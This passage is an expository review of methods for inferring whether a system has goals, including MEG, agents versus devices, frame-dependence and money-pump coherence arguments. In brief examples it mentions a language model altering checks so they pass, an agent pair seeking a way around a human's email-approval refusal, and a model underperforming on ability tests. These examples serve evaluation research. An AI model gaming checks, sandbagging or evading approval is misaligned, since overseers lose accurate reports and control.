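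### Naming the outcome in advance

The easiest remedy is to write the outcome down before looking at the data. Shah's construction chooses a utility function to fit the history, so it fails if the investigator has to commit to one first. If someone predicts that the robot is trying to reach the wall and it twitches on the spot, the prediction is wrong, even if another utility function would fit the twitching.

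An investigator could still predict the exact history "left, right, right". That prediction would come true by chance one time in eight. If it came true every time, the investigator would have learned only that the robot follows a fixed sequence. Naming the outcome in advance prevents people from inventing goals afterwards, but they still need to compare the goal with a simpler rule. Somebody also has to choose which variables count as outcomes before calculating maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy.

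The main drawback of choosing the outcomes in advance is that investigators find only the goals they thought of. If they test only whether a mouse goes for the cheese, they may miss that it is looking for a way out. A list fixed too early can also be too coarse. Investigators who listed only "home", "Rome" and "mountains" as Maurice's outcomes would wrongly conclude that he has no stable ranking. Statisticians usually deal with this problem by dividing the data, using one part to look for a hypothesis and the other to test it. That works for a shopper with three years of receipts, but less well for a cabinet that has passed only four budgets, because there is little data to divide.

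### Wanting to lose, or playing badly

Suppose the investigator has fixed the outcomes of a chess game as win, draw and loss, and watches Ann lose every game. It seems natural to say that she wants to win and plays badly, but she might also want to lose and be good at it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle questions of this kind.

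They divide the explanation of a policy into two parts. A *reward function* *R* represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how the person acts on those wants, including any biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees π and has to work out both *p* and *R*, which is like having to name two numbers when told that their product is 12.

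In one position Ann has three moves, which give her winning chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and no draws are possible. She plays the third, which gives away her queen. Her move fits a pair in which she values losing and picks the move that best serves that goal, but it also fits a pair in which she values winning and picks the move that serves it worst. Both pairs predict the same move here and in every other position, because reversing the goal and reversing the planner cancel out. In symbols, if −*p* is the planner defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*). Watching more games can't show which pair is right, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows Ann's policy perfectly. *Any* reward function is compatible with her play, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs what Ann does.

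Armstrong and Mindermann also show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But several absurd pairs are about as simple as the policy. In one, Ann wants nothing and her planner simply produces her moves. In another, which is Shah's construction again, she is a perfect maximiser whose reward is 1 for the moves she actually makes. Reversing both her goal and her planner gives a pair about as simple as the original, since it takes only two changes of sign.

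The believable explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify where Ann makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the believable explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by examples, whereas the result about reversed goals is proved, assuming a programming language whose basic operations are short.

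Fernandez's test and this result are compatible. A short program that predicts Ann's moves may well contain a way of evaluating chess positions, which is good evidence that her play has something to do with winning and losing. But the program's simplicity doesn't show whether she is trying to win or to lose. A helper who wrongly guessed that she wanted to lose would harm her by steering her into ever quicker defeats.

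People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what humans are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions*. For Ann, we need only assume that nobody is reliably worse than chance at what they are trying to do. We can then set her chess puzzles and offer a prize for each correct solution. If she solves them, she can see good moves, and her lost games need another explanation. If she fails at the puzzles too, bad play is the better explanation. A sceptic could say that Ann hates prizes and reliably picks the wrong way to avoid them, and no behaviour would refute this. It's reasonable to reject that claim, but the investigator should write down the assumption used to reject it.

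### Where the system begins and ends

The candidate system also needs a boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until somebody makes several choices, together called a *reference frame*. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it encounters. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

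The boundary of a system can depend on what it is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person using a stick may be holding a thing, or feeling and acting with an extended arm, depending on the activity. For a program that learns through a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only the last few layers. This choice can change which policy counts as best for the program. We also need to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall isn't the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over. A formal method for finding such sources can give different answers when the investigator describes the same situation with different causal variables.

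Abel and colleagues use the triviality problem to argue that we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". They also consider whether a policy adapts if it always gives the same response to the same input. It does if any change of output counts, since different inputs get different responses, but not if adapting means changing the rule itself.

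Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave the formal definition and proof to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that, for each condition, some frame gives one answer and another frame gives the opposite. They don't show that the two frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, but leave the question open. Some verdicts also stay the same under every sensible choice. For example, a mouse still gets to the cheese whether or not we count its whiskers as part of it. A careful investigator can therefore try two or three boundaries and report whether the result changes.

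For a three-party cabinet, the answer probably depends on which system is tested. If the system is one minister, the actions are speeches and votes, and the goal might be to keep a seat. If it's the cabinet, the actions are joint decisions, and a minister's resignation is an event inside the system. If it's the state, the actions include the payments and inspections of thousands of officials, many of whom stay on when the cabinet falls. Replacing parts of a system helps show where a goal belongs. If a new finance minister arrives and the budgets keep to the same pattern, the goal behind them was probably not the old minister's own. If the pattern also survives an election that replaces every minister, the goal is unlikely to belong to that cabinet.

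People often use the same name for a trained language model, one of its many conversations, the character in its text and the model with its tools, so these systems are easy to confuse. If a model writes a story about a detective who hunts a thief, catching the thief is the detective's goal. To find out whether the model also has that goal, we can keep the same model, change the character and check whether the goal remains.

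*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) defines the system it tests narrowly. Each trial is one request and one reply, with no memory of earlier trials and no standing instructions from a developer. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording on a choice, but it could not reveal a goal that takes several steps to pursue.

*AgentFlow* (2026) describes a small program with two components that it calls agents. The first can search the web and hand work over to the second. The second can send email but needs approval each time, and the two share a memory. Suppose we suspect that something here is trying to get a report to a customer. Neither component can both search for the report's contents and send it, so the pair is a better candidate than either alone. If we count the person who approves the emails as outside the system, a refusal is an obstacle, and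 we can watch whether the pair looks for a way around it. If we count that person as part of the system, the refusal is one of the system's own decisions, and so is evidence against the system having that goal.

### A hypothesis sheet

Before testing, the investigator can record these choices in a form like this one, filled in for a mouse, a grocery chain and a language model that fixes software.

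| | Mouse | Grocery chain | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | The whole animal, without the maze | The company, acting through its board and managers, without shareholders or suppliers | One version of a model with its tools, notes and instructions, during one repair, without the user |
| **Actions** | Turning, stopping, going back | Setting prices, opening and closing shops | Editing files, running checks, sending messages |
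| **Outcome pursued** | Eating the cheese | A larger share of grocery sales in its region | A program that works as the user described |
| **Competing outcome** | Returning to where it ate yesterday | Higher profit | Checks that pass, whether or not the program works |
| **Assumed knowledge and ability** | Can smell which arm holds the cheese | Managers see regional sales figures and know that lower prices attract customers | Has repaired similar faults in separate trials |
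| **Rule without a goal** | Always turn left | Match the cheapest competitor's prices | Change whichever line the error message names |
| **Evidence against** | The cheese moves to the right arm and most runs still go left | Its share falls, no competitor has cut prices, and it does nothing for a year | It alters the checks so that they pass, then stops |
| **Range** | This maze, before feeding | This region, over five years | Faults of similar size in the same programming language |

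If the grocery chain does nothing about its falling share, the investigator may replace "a larger share" with "higher profit". That is a new hypothesis, and the investigator needs new sales figures to test it, because he or she used the old ones to form it.

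## Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a rule

A mouse in a maze may be after the cheese, or it may be following the rule "always turn left". Each hypothesis predicts some of the mouse's turns correctly and gets others wrong. To compare them fairly, an investigator has to convert each into a forecast that gives a probability to every possible turn, then check which forecast gave the actual turns a higher probability. Researchers have developed two main versions of this test. One compares goals with rules, and the other measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

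### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues consider any system that takes inputs and returns outputs. They describe it as a device by giving a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, or as an agent by giving a goal and predicting that the system will mostly do what serves it. They can describe any system either way, so they ask which kind of description makes its behaviour more probable.

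Nobody knows beforehand which rule or goal to use, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates. Let *D* be the probability that the mixture of devices gives to the observed moves, and *A* the probability that the mixture of agents gives to them. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule says

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

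The calculation of *A* comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical methods assume the behaviour is optimal, while later ones allow for random errors. Both assume that a reward exists, so they would find one even for a stone. Orseau and colleagues use the same mathematics to ask whether a goal is worth attributing at all.

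The agents in their mixture make mistakes. At each step an agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, they average over all its values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves, exactly one of which is best at each step, and the system makes *T* moves, of which *K* are best for a given goal. The average is then

P(moves | goal) = (1/3)^(*T* − *K*) × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *K*)],

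where C(*T*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* moves out of *T*. The factor 1/3 appears because a wrong move could be any of the other three.

Suppose there are four candidate goals, each with weight 1/4, and six moves that are all best for the same goal. The moves have probability 1/7 under that goal, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28 to *A*. If none of the moves serves any other goal, the other three goals together add only about 0.00015, so *A* is about 1/28, or 0.036.

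*D* depends on how repetitive the moves are. The devices react to a *context*, which consists of the system's last move and what is now in front of it. After *n* visits to a context, *m* of which led to a certain move, the mixture gives that move a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 4). Every move therefore has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit.

If each of the six moves falls in a new context, *D* = (1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096, and the probability that the system is an agent is (1/28) / (1/28 + 1/4,096), or about 99 per cent. If the system makes the same move six times in the same context, as it would in a long corridor, *D* = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84, and the probability that it is an agent falls to 75 per cent. The moves serve the goal equally well in both cases, but in the corridor the rule "keep going" also predicts them fairly well.

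The device description can predict behaviour better than the agent description, as it does for a system that follows walls. Suppose the system walks two laps of a square corridor, with twelve moves to a lap, and turns left whenever it faces a wall. It meets four contexts twice (the corners) and four contexts four times (the straight stretches), and always responds to each in the same way. Each corner context contributes a factor of 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, and each straight one 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35, so *D* = (1/10)⁴ × (1/35)⁴, or about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹. If half the moves lead towards each goal and half away from it, with one best move at every point, the formula for the agents gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ with *T* = 24 and *K* = 12. The device description therefore gives the observed moves a probability roughly 2,400 times higher.

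### Results in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which is a possible goal. A deterministic rule chooses one of four moves based on which of six kinds of cell is in front of the triangle and which of four moves it made last. That gives 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. They measure how badly the goal-based and rule-based explanations predicted a path by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability each gave it. The unit is the *nat*, and each extra nat means the probability was about 2.7 times lower.

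| Path of the triangle | Cost for devices | Cost for agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Gives up one balloon for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

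(For the wall-follower they also print a gap of 17.24 nats, although the two costs differ by 25.46. The device wins overwhelmingly either way.)

The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so it is hard to produce even an inefficient route to it with a simple rule. A system can therefore give good evidence of having a goal even if it pursues that goal badly.

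The triangle that gave up one balloon for another would have failed the test if its goal had to stay fixed, because the agent description scored 92.14 nats and the device description 64.49, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, and the agent score fell to 30.30. Each switch makes the agent description less probable. Without that penalty, the goal could change freely at every step and fit almost any path.

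The random moves show a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. The test gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, but only because the rules predicted the moves less badly than the goals did. Treating each of the 100 moves as a roll of a fair four-sided die predicts them better than either description, with a total log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats. An investigator should therefore include chance as a third candidate.

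The verdict also depends on how we penalise complexity in agents and devices. In principle, the devices could include every computer program, with longer programs getting less weight. But some of those programs contain a planner that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the planner's length to the description, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so they would increase the penalty on complicated goals to compensate. These changes are reasonable, but different observers could set the penalties differently.

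In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grid worlds, and propose a measure that needs no list of goals. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first is to draw a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second is to draw a policy at random. The more likely a policy is under the first method compared with the second, the more goal-directed it is. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate this ratio in thousands of artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, and policies that did so less often tended to score higher. Relying on this feature could give a misleadingly low score to an animal whose goal is to remain in its nest.

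### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduced MEG, which compares a goal with chance instead of with rules.

The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese leaves open how reliably the mouse will go the right way. If we assumed that it always goes the right way, a single wrong turn would have probability zero and refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the policy with the highest *entropy*. Choosing any other policy would mean assuming something about the mouse beyond how well it does.

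For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × EU(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*d*′, *s*)),

where *s* is what the mouse observes, *d* is a move, EU is the expected utility of that move, and the sum runs over all available moves *d*′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. As β increases it picks the better move more reliably, and in the limit it always does. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to pick the worse move.

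MEG is then the largest value, over all β, of the average of

ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of available moves and the average is over what the mouse really does. The second term is the score of a random guess. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse knows which. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. The formula gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because it makes the formula's probability 0.8 as well. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese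 scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

We can read these numbers as strength of evidence. If the first mouse goes to the cheese on eight runs out of ten, the goal makes those runs about seven times as probable as chance does. Ten perfect runs would be 1,024 times as probable. Overstating the mouse's rationality makes the predictions worse. With β = 2, the model gives the mouse a 98 per cent chance of finding the cheese on each run, so the misses, one run in five, make it predict worse than chance.

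When the sequence of decisions is longer, the value of a move has to include what may follow from it. A computer searches for β step by step, raising it when the real system gets more utility than the model does and lowering it when the real system gets less.

### What changes the score and what doesn't

Multiplying a utility function by two doesn't change what anyone wants, so it shouldn't change the score. It doesn't change the MEG score, because if the utilities double, the best β halves and the policy stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues compare this with a cruder method that fixes β at 1. Under that method, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so the same behaviour would be scored as more goal-directed.

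The score also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by −1, because β can change sign. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. This is deliberate, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's results came about by accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as consistently finding it. Similarly, Ann, the chess player who loses every game, scores as high for wanting to win as for wanting to lose. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance.

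A system scores zero for any outcome that it can't affect, because every policy then achieves the same utility and the most random one chooses every action with equal probability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this with a maze that contains no cheese, where random wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They object that zero is also the highest score available there, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. If the score measures evidence of a goal, zero is correct for a mouse that wanders at random. But a mouse that systematically searches the maze after somebody has removed the cheese also gets zero, even though it has the goal. To detect that goal, an investigator would have to model the maze as the mouse expects it to be, with cheese in it.

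The highest possible score is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. Twenty choices between four moves allow a score of up to 27.7 nats, while one choice between two moves allows at most 0.69. A higher score in a larger maze may therefore only reflect more opportunities to gather evidence, so it is safest to compare scores within the same task.

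### Two experiments in CliffWorld

When the utility function is unknown, one can look for the function that gives the highest MEG. For the mouse there are only three cases to test, since it may prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it up a square. Each step on the goal square adds 10 points, each step on a cliff square subtracts 10, and any other step subtracts 1.

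The first experiment mixed more and more random moves into an optimal policy. The score for the true reward was 2.4 nats with 10 per cent random moves, 0.2 with 50 per cent, and almost zero from 70 per cent on. The best utility function the network found scored higher but also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 to about 0.1.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the policy was pursuing the true reward whenever it wasn't moving at random. The gap probably arises because MEG's model treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as rare, whereas these policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that all mistakes are equally likely, so their agents would fit this behaviour better. Both methods rely on an assumption about how a system makes mistakes, and if that assumption is wrong, they can fail to identify the right goal.

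In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured a policy that was optimal for each. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They describe this as a decrease, which is right overall, although the score rises slightly at the last step. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence of a goal. The scores for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicts that very well. (For a single goal square, the search found only 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, which suggests that it missed the best function.)

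The wrong goal can therefore get the highest score. With four goal squares, the policy was optimal for reaching any of them, but a narrower goal predicted it much better. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the general problem when they ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Removing the nearest squares, or the usual cheese, might show which goal is right, but observing more of the same runs won't.

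The score alone also can't show whether a system ultimately wants an outcome or only the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If getting the cheese depends only on where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores at least as high for reaching the right spot as for getting the cheese. This helps an investigator who can't wait for distant outcomes, because evidence of a plan for next week must already show up in what the system does about tomorrow.

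### Permissible attributions

Both methods try to measure how strong the evidence for a goal is. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask only which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to a system without contradiction. They represent the goals and beliefs together as an imagined environment in which an event called success may occur. An attribution is *permissible* if the system's policy gives the best possible chance of success happening at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

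Under this definition, every system has some permissible attribution. For example, every policy is equally good in an environment where success never happens. A stricter condition is that the system's policy be the *only* best one, so that we can predict exactly what it will do from the attribution. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system meets this condition for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), constructs the environment for the proof. Any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to a state of "doom" in which success is impossible. This construction resembles Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

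A random policy can't be the only best one because it is an average of deterministic policies. If a mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success lies between those of "always left" and "always right", so at least one of those policies does as well as the coin toss. This can fail when the system's abilities are limited. For example, suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He takes the wrong exit if he always turns off, and misses both if he never does. If he turns off with probability ½ at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

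Orseau and colleagues fixed the environment, allowed four goals and tested whether a goal or a rule predicted behaviour better. They didn't treat being optimal for some goal as the mark of an agent. McGregor and colleagues say that their result calls into question whether anyone could distinguish agents from devices in this way, but their theorem doesn't make the wall-follower's path any more probable under those four goals. It does show that the test depends on restricting the environment and goals, so an investigator has to be able to defend those restrictions. McGregor and colleagues count it as a limitation that their framework doesn't determine which permissible attributions are better, and they doubt that the attribution with doom in it would ever be useful.

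### Limits of the scores

The choice of variables can greatly change a MEG score. Suppose the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time always follows the smell, but its nose is poor, so the smell seems to come from the correct side on only 80 per cent of runs. If we treat the cheese's location as its input, the mouse scores 0.19, but if we treat the smell as its input, it gets the full 0.69 because it always makes the best choice given what it knows. A system may also look aimless if we don't measure the outcome it cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score means only a lack of evidence of goal-directedness in the chosen variables.

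Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such cases that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a system fits a modelling framework. This seems too strong. Once someone has chosen the variables and the model of mistakes, the score does not depend on who calculates it, and others can check whether it holds under different choices.

MEG also requires access to the environment. An investigator can estimate what the system does from recorded behaviour, but must run other policies in the environment to find out what a goal would predict. This is easy in CliffWorld and feasible with mice. Nobody can rerun a cabinet's four budgets with different votes, so an investigator would need a model of how voters and coalition partners would have reacted, and the score would be no more reliable than that model.

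The amount of computation also grows quickly. MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be unmanageable when there are many variables, and their own experiments are small. Other agents make the calculation harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one runs away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to do. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Predicting any vote in a three-party cabinet involves the same difficulty.

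A score holds only for the situations the system met. Imagine two mice that would act identically everywhere except at their first choice, which is between two doors. One goes left into a maze, makes twenty correct two-way choices in a row and gets the cheese. The other goes right, where there are also twenty choices but none of them leads to cheese. The first mouse can score up to 21 × ln 2 ≈ 14.6 nats, while the second scores practically nothing, even though it would have done just as well in the maze.

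High scores don't guarantee good predictions elsewhere either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even for systems that are much easier to predict than most. It assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and that the system always does what it believes best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the situation observed. In the paper's example, a medical program chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. The patients are then given a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different sets of beliefs fit everything observed before this change. Under one set, the first treatment now succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so the program should choose the second. Under the other, the probabilities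 are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should choose the first. More observations of the original patients can't show which treatment it will choose. In other cases, the observations do rule out some decisions.

### Scoring a language model

MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model by how well a goal predicts its text would reveal little, because the text consists of the model's own actions, which brings back the triviality problem. A model that always outputs the most probable of 100,000 possible fragments would get the maximum score of ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, per fragment, whether it wrote a careful plan or nonsense.

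The outcomes should therefore be things that the text brings about, such as whether a repaired program works. They should also include whether the text does what the user asked. A model that repairs programs or translates letters, depending on the request, doesn't consistently pursue either result, but the goal "do what the instruction says" predicts both behaviours.

To make such a test possible, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. The model received a full text map and chose one step at a time, so the researchers could compare each step with the best one. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. That counts against any rule tied to one direction, such as "usually go right".

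Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. "Reach the goal square" predicts most of what the model does, but not these errors. A habit of fetching keys, perhaps learned from text about games, predicts them better. They compared the model with optimal policies, not with such rules, so their results don't show how much of its success a rule could also explain. In a grid without walls, for example, the rule "step towards the goal square" is already optimal.

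Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may lack the skill that a task requires. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. The scale runs from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use, with negative scores for models that do worse than random. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from blocks of unknown height. If random building reaches 10 centimetres on average, and a model that measures as well as this one can would reach 50, then a model that builds a 30-centimetre tower scores (30 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.5. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does its best. The method depends on measuring the abilities correctly, though. A model that makes as little effort in the separate ability tests as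 in the task will look fully goal-directed.

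## Testing whether choices fit a single ranking

The tests so far require a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese. An investigator who doesn't know what a shopper wants can still test for coherence by checking whether the shopper's choices fit a single ranking. The mouse whose choices among cheese, seeds and chocolate went in a circle fails this test, whatever its goal.

### Four conditions on preferences

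The best-known standard of coherence comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. (A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1.) Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the chooser ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
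- *Transitivity*: a chooser that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Independence*: a chooser that prefers X to Y still prefers X after we mix both with the same third lottery. For any Z and any probability *p* between 0 and 1, it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.
- *Continuity*: if a chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y in its ranking, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

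Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to seeds. Independence requires it to also prefer a tunnel that holds cheese on half of all runs to one that holds seeds on half of all runs, if both are otherwise empty. Continuity requires it to prefer a high enough chance of cheese to guaranteed seeds, and guaranteed seeds to a low enough chance of cheese. People may well violate continuity. For example, someone violates it if they like gaining a coin but would refuse the coin at any risk of death, however small.

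Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can also use the axioms to find these utilities. If we assign 1 to getting cheese and 0 to getting nothing, and the mouse is indifferent between getting seeds for certain and a 40 per cent chance of cheese, then seeds have a utility of 0.4. The theorem doesn't imply that the mouse calculates anything, or that a chooser who breaks an axiom will suffer for it.

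### Charging for a cycle

The *money pump* is the usual argument that incoherence is costly. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a coin to swap what she has for something she prefers. She owns A and has ten coins. A dealer offers her C for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. She accepts every offer, so she owns A again but has only seven coins, and after two more rounds she has one.

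Sensible people could end up with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a story about a new professor comparing three job contracts. Given any two, he prefers the more prestigious job when the salaries are close and the better-paid one when they are far apart. His preferences form a cycle, and the dean charges him $20 each time he swaps one contract for another he prefers.

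Gustafsson doesn't find the simple pump convincing, because a chooser who knows all the offers in advance can look ahead. The woman can see that if she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting B therefore means ending up with A and three coins fewer, so she prefers to stop at C. She has then paid one coin for something she prefers to A, and has no reason to complain.

But a cleverer dealer can exploit her foresight. He tells her that if she pays him one coin now, she can keep A and he will leave. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for C, also free. She reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. The middle offer is then a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and keeping A for one coin. She prefers A to B by more than a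 coin, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

She may never meet such a dealer. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that this doesn't matter, because the loss is only a symptom of the fault in her preferences. Whichever of the three items she has, she would rather have one of the others, so no choice can satisfy her. An investigator can therefore test for the fault by looking for cycles in what somebody chooses, without taking their money.

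### Gaps in the ranking

A money pump of this kind gives a reason to avoid cyclic preferences. Completeness is harder to defend, because someone can choose between X and Y without preferring one or being indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Somebody who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. But somebody who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. No utility function can represent such a gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

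Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems as proof that any system that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away something it values. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they don't restrict preferences. The Complete Class Theorem shows that only expected utility maximisers are sure to avoid policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

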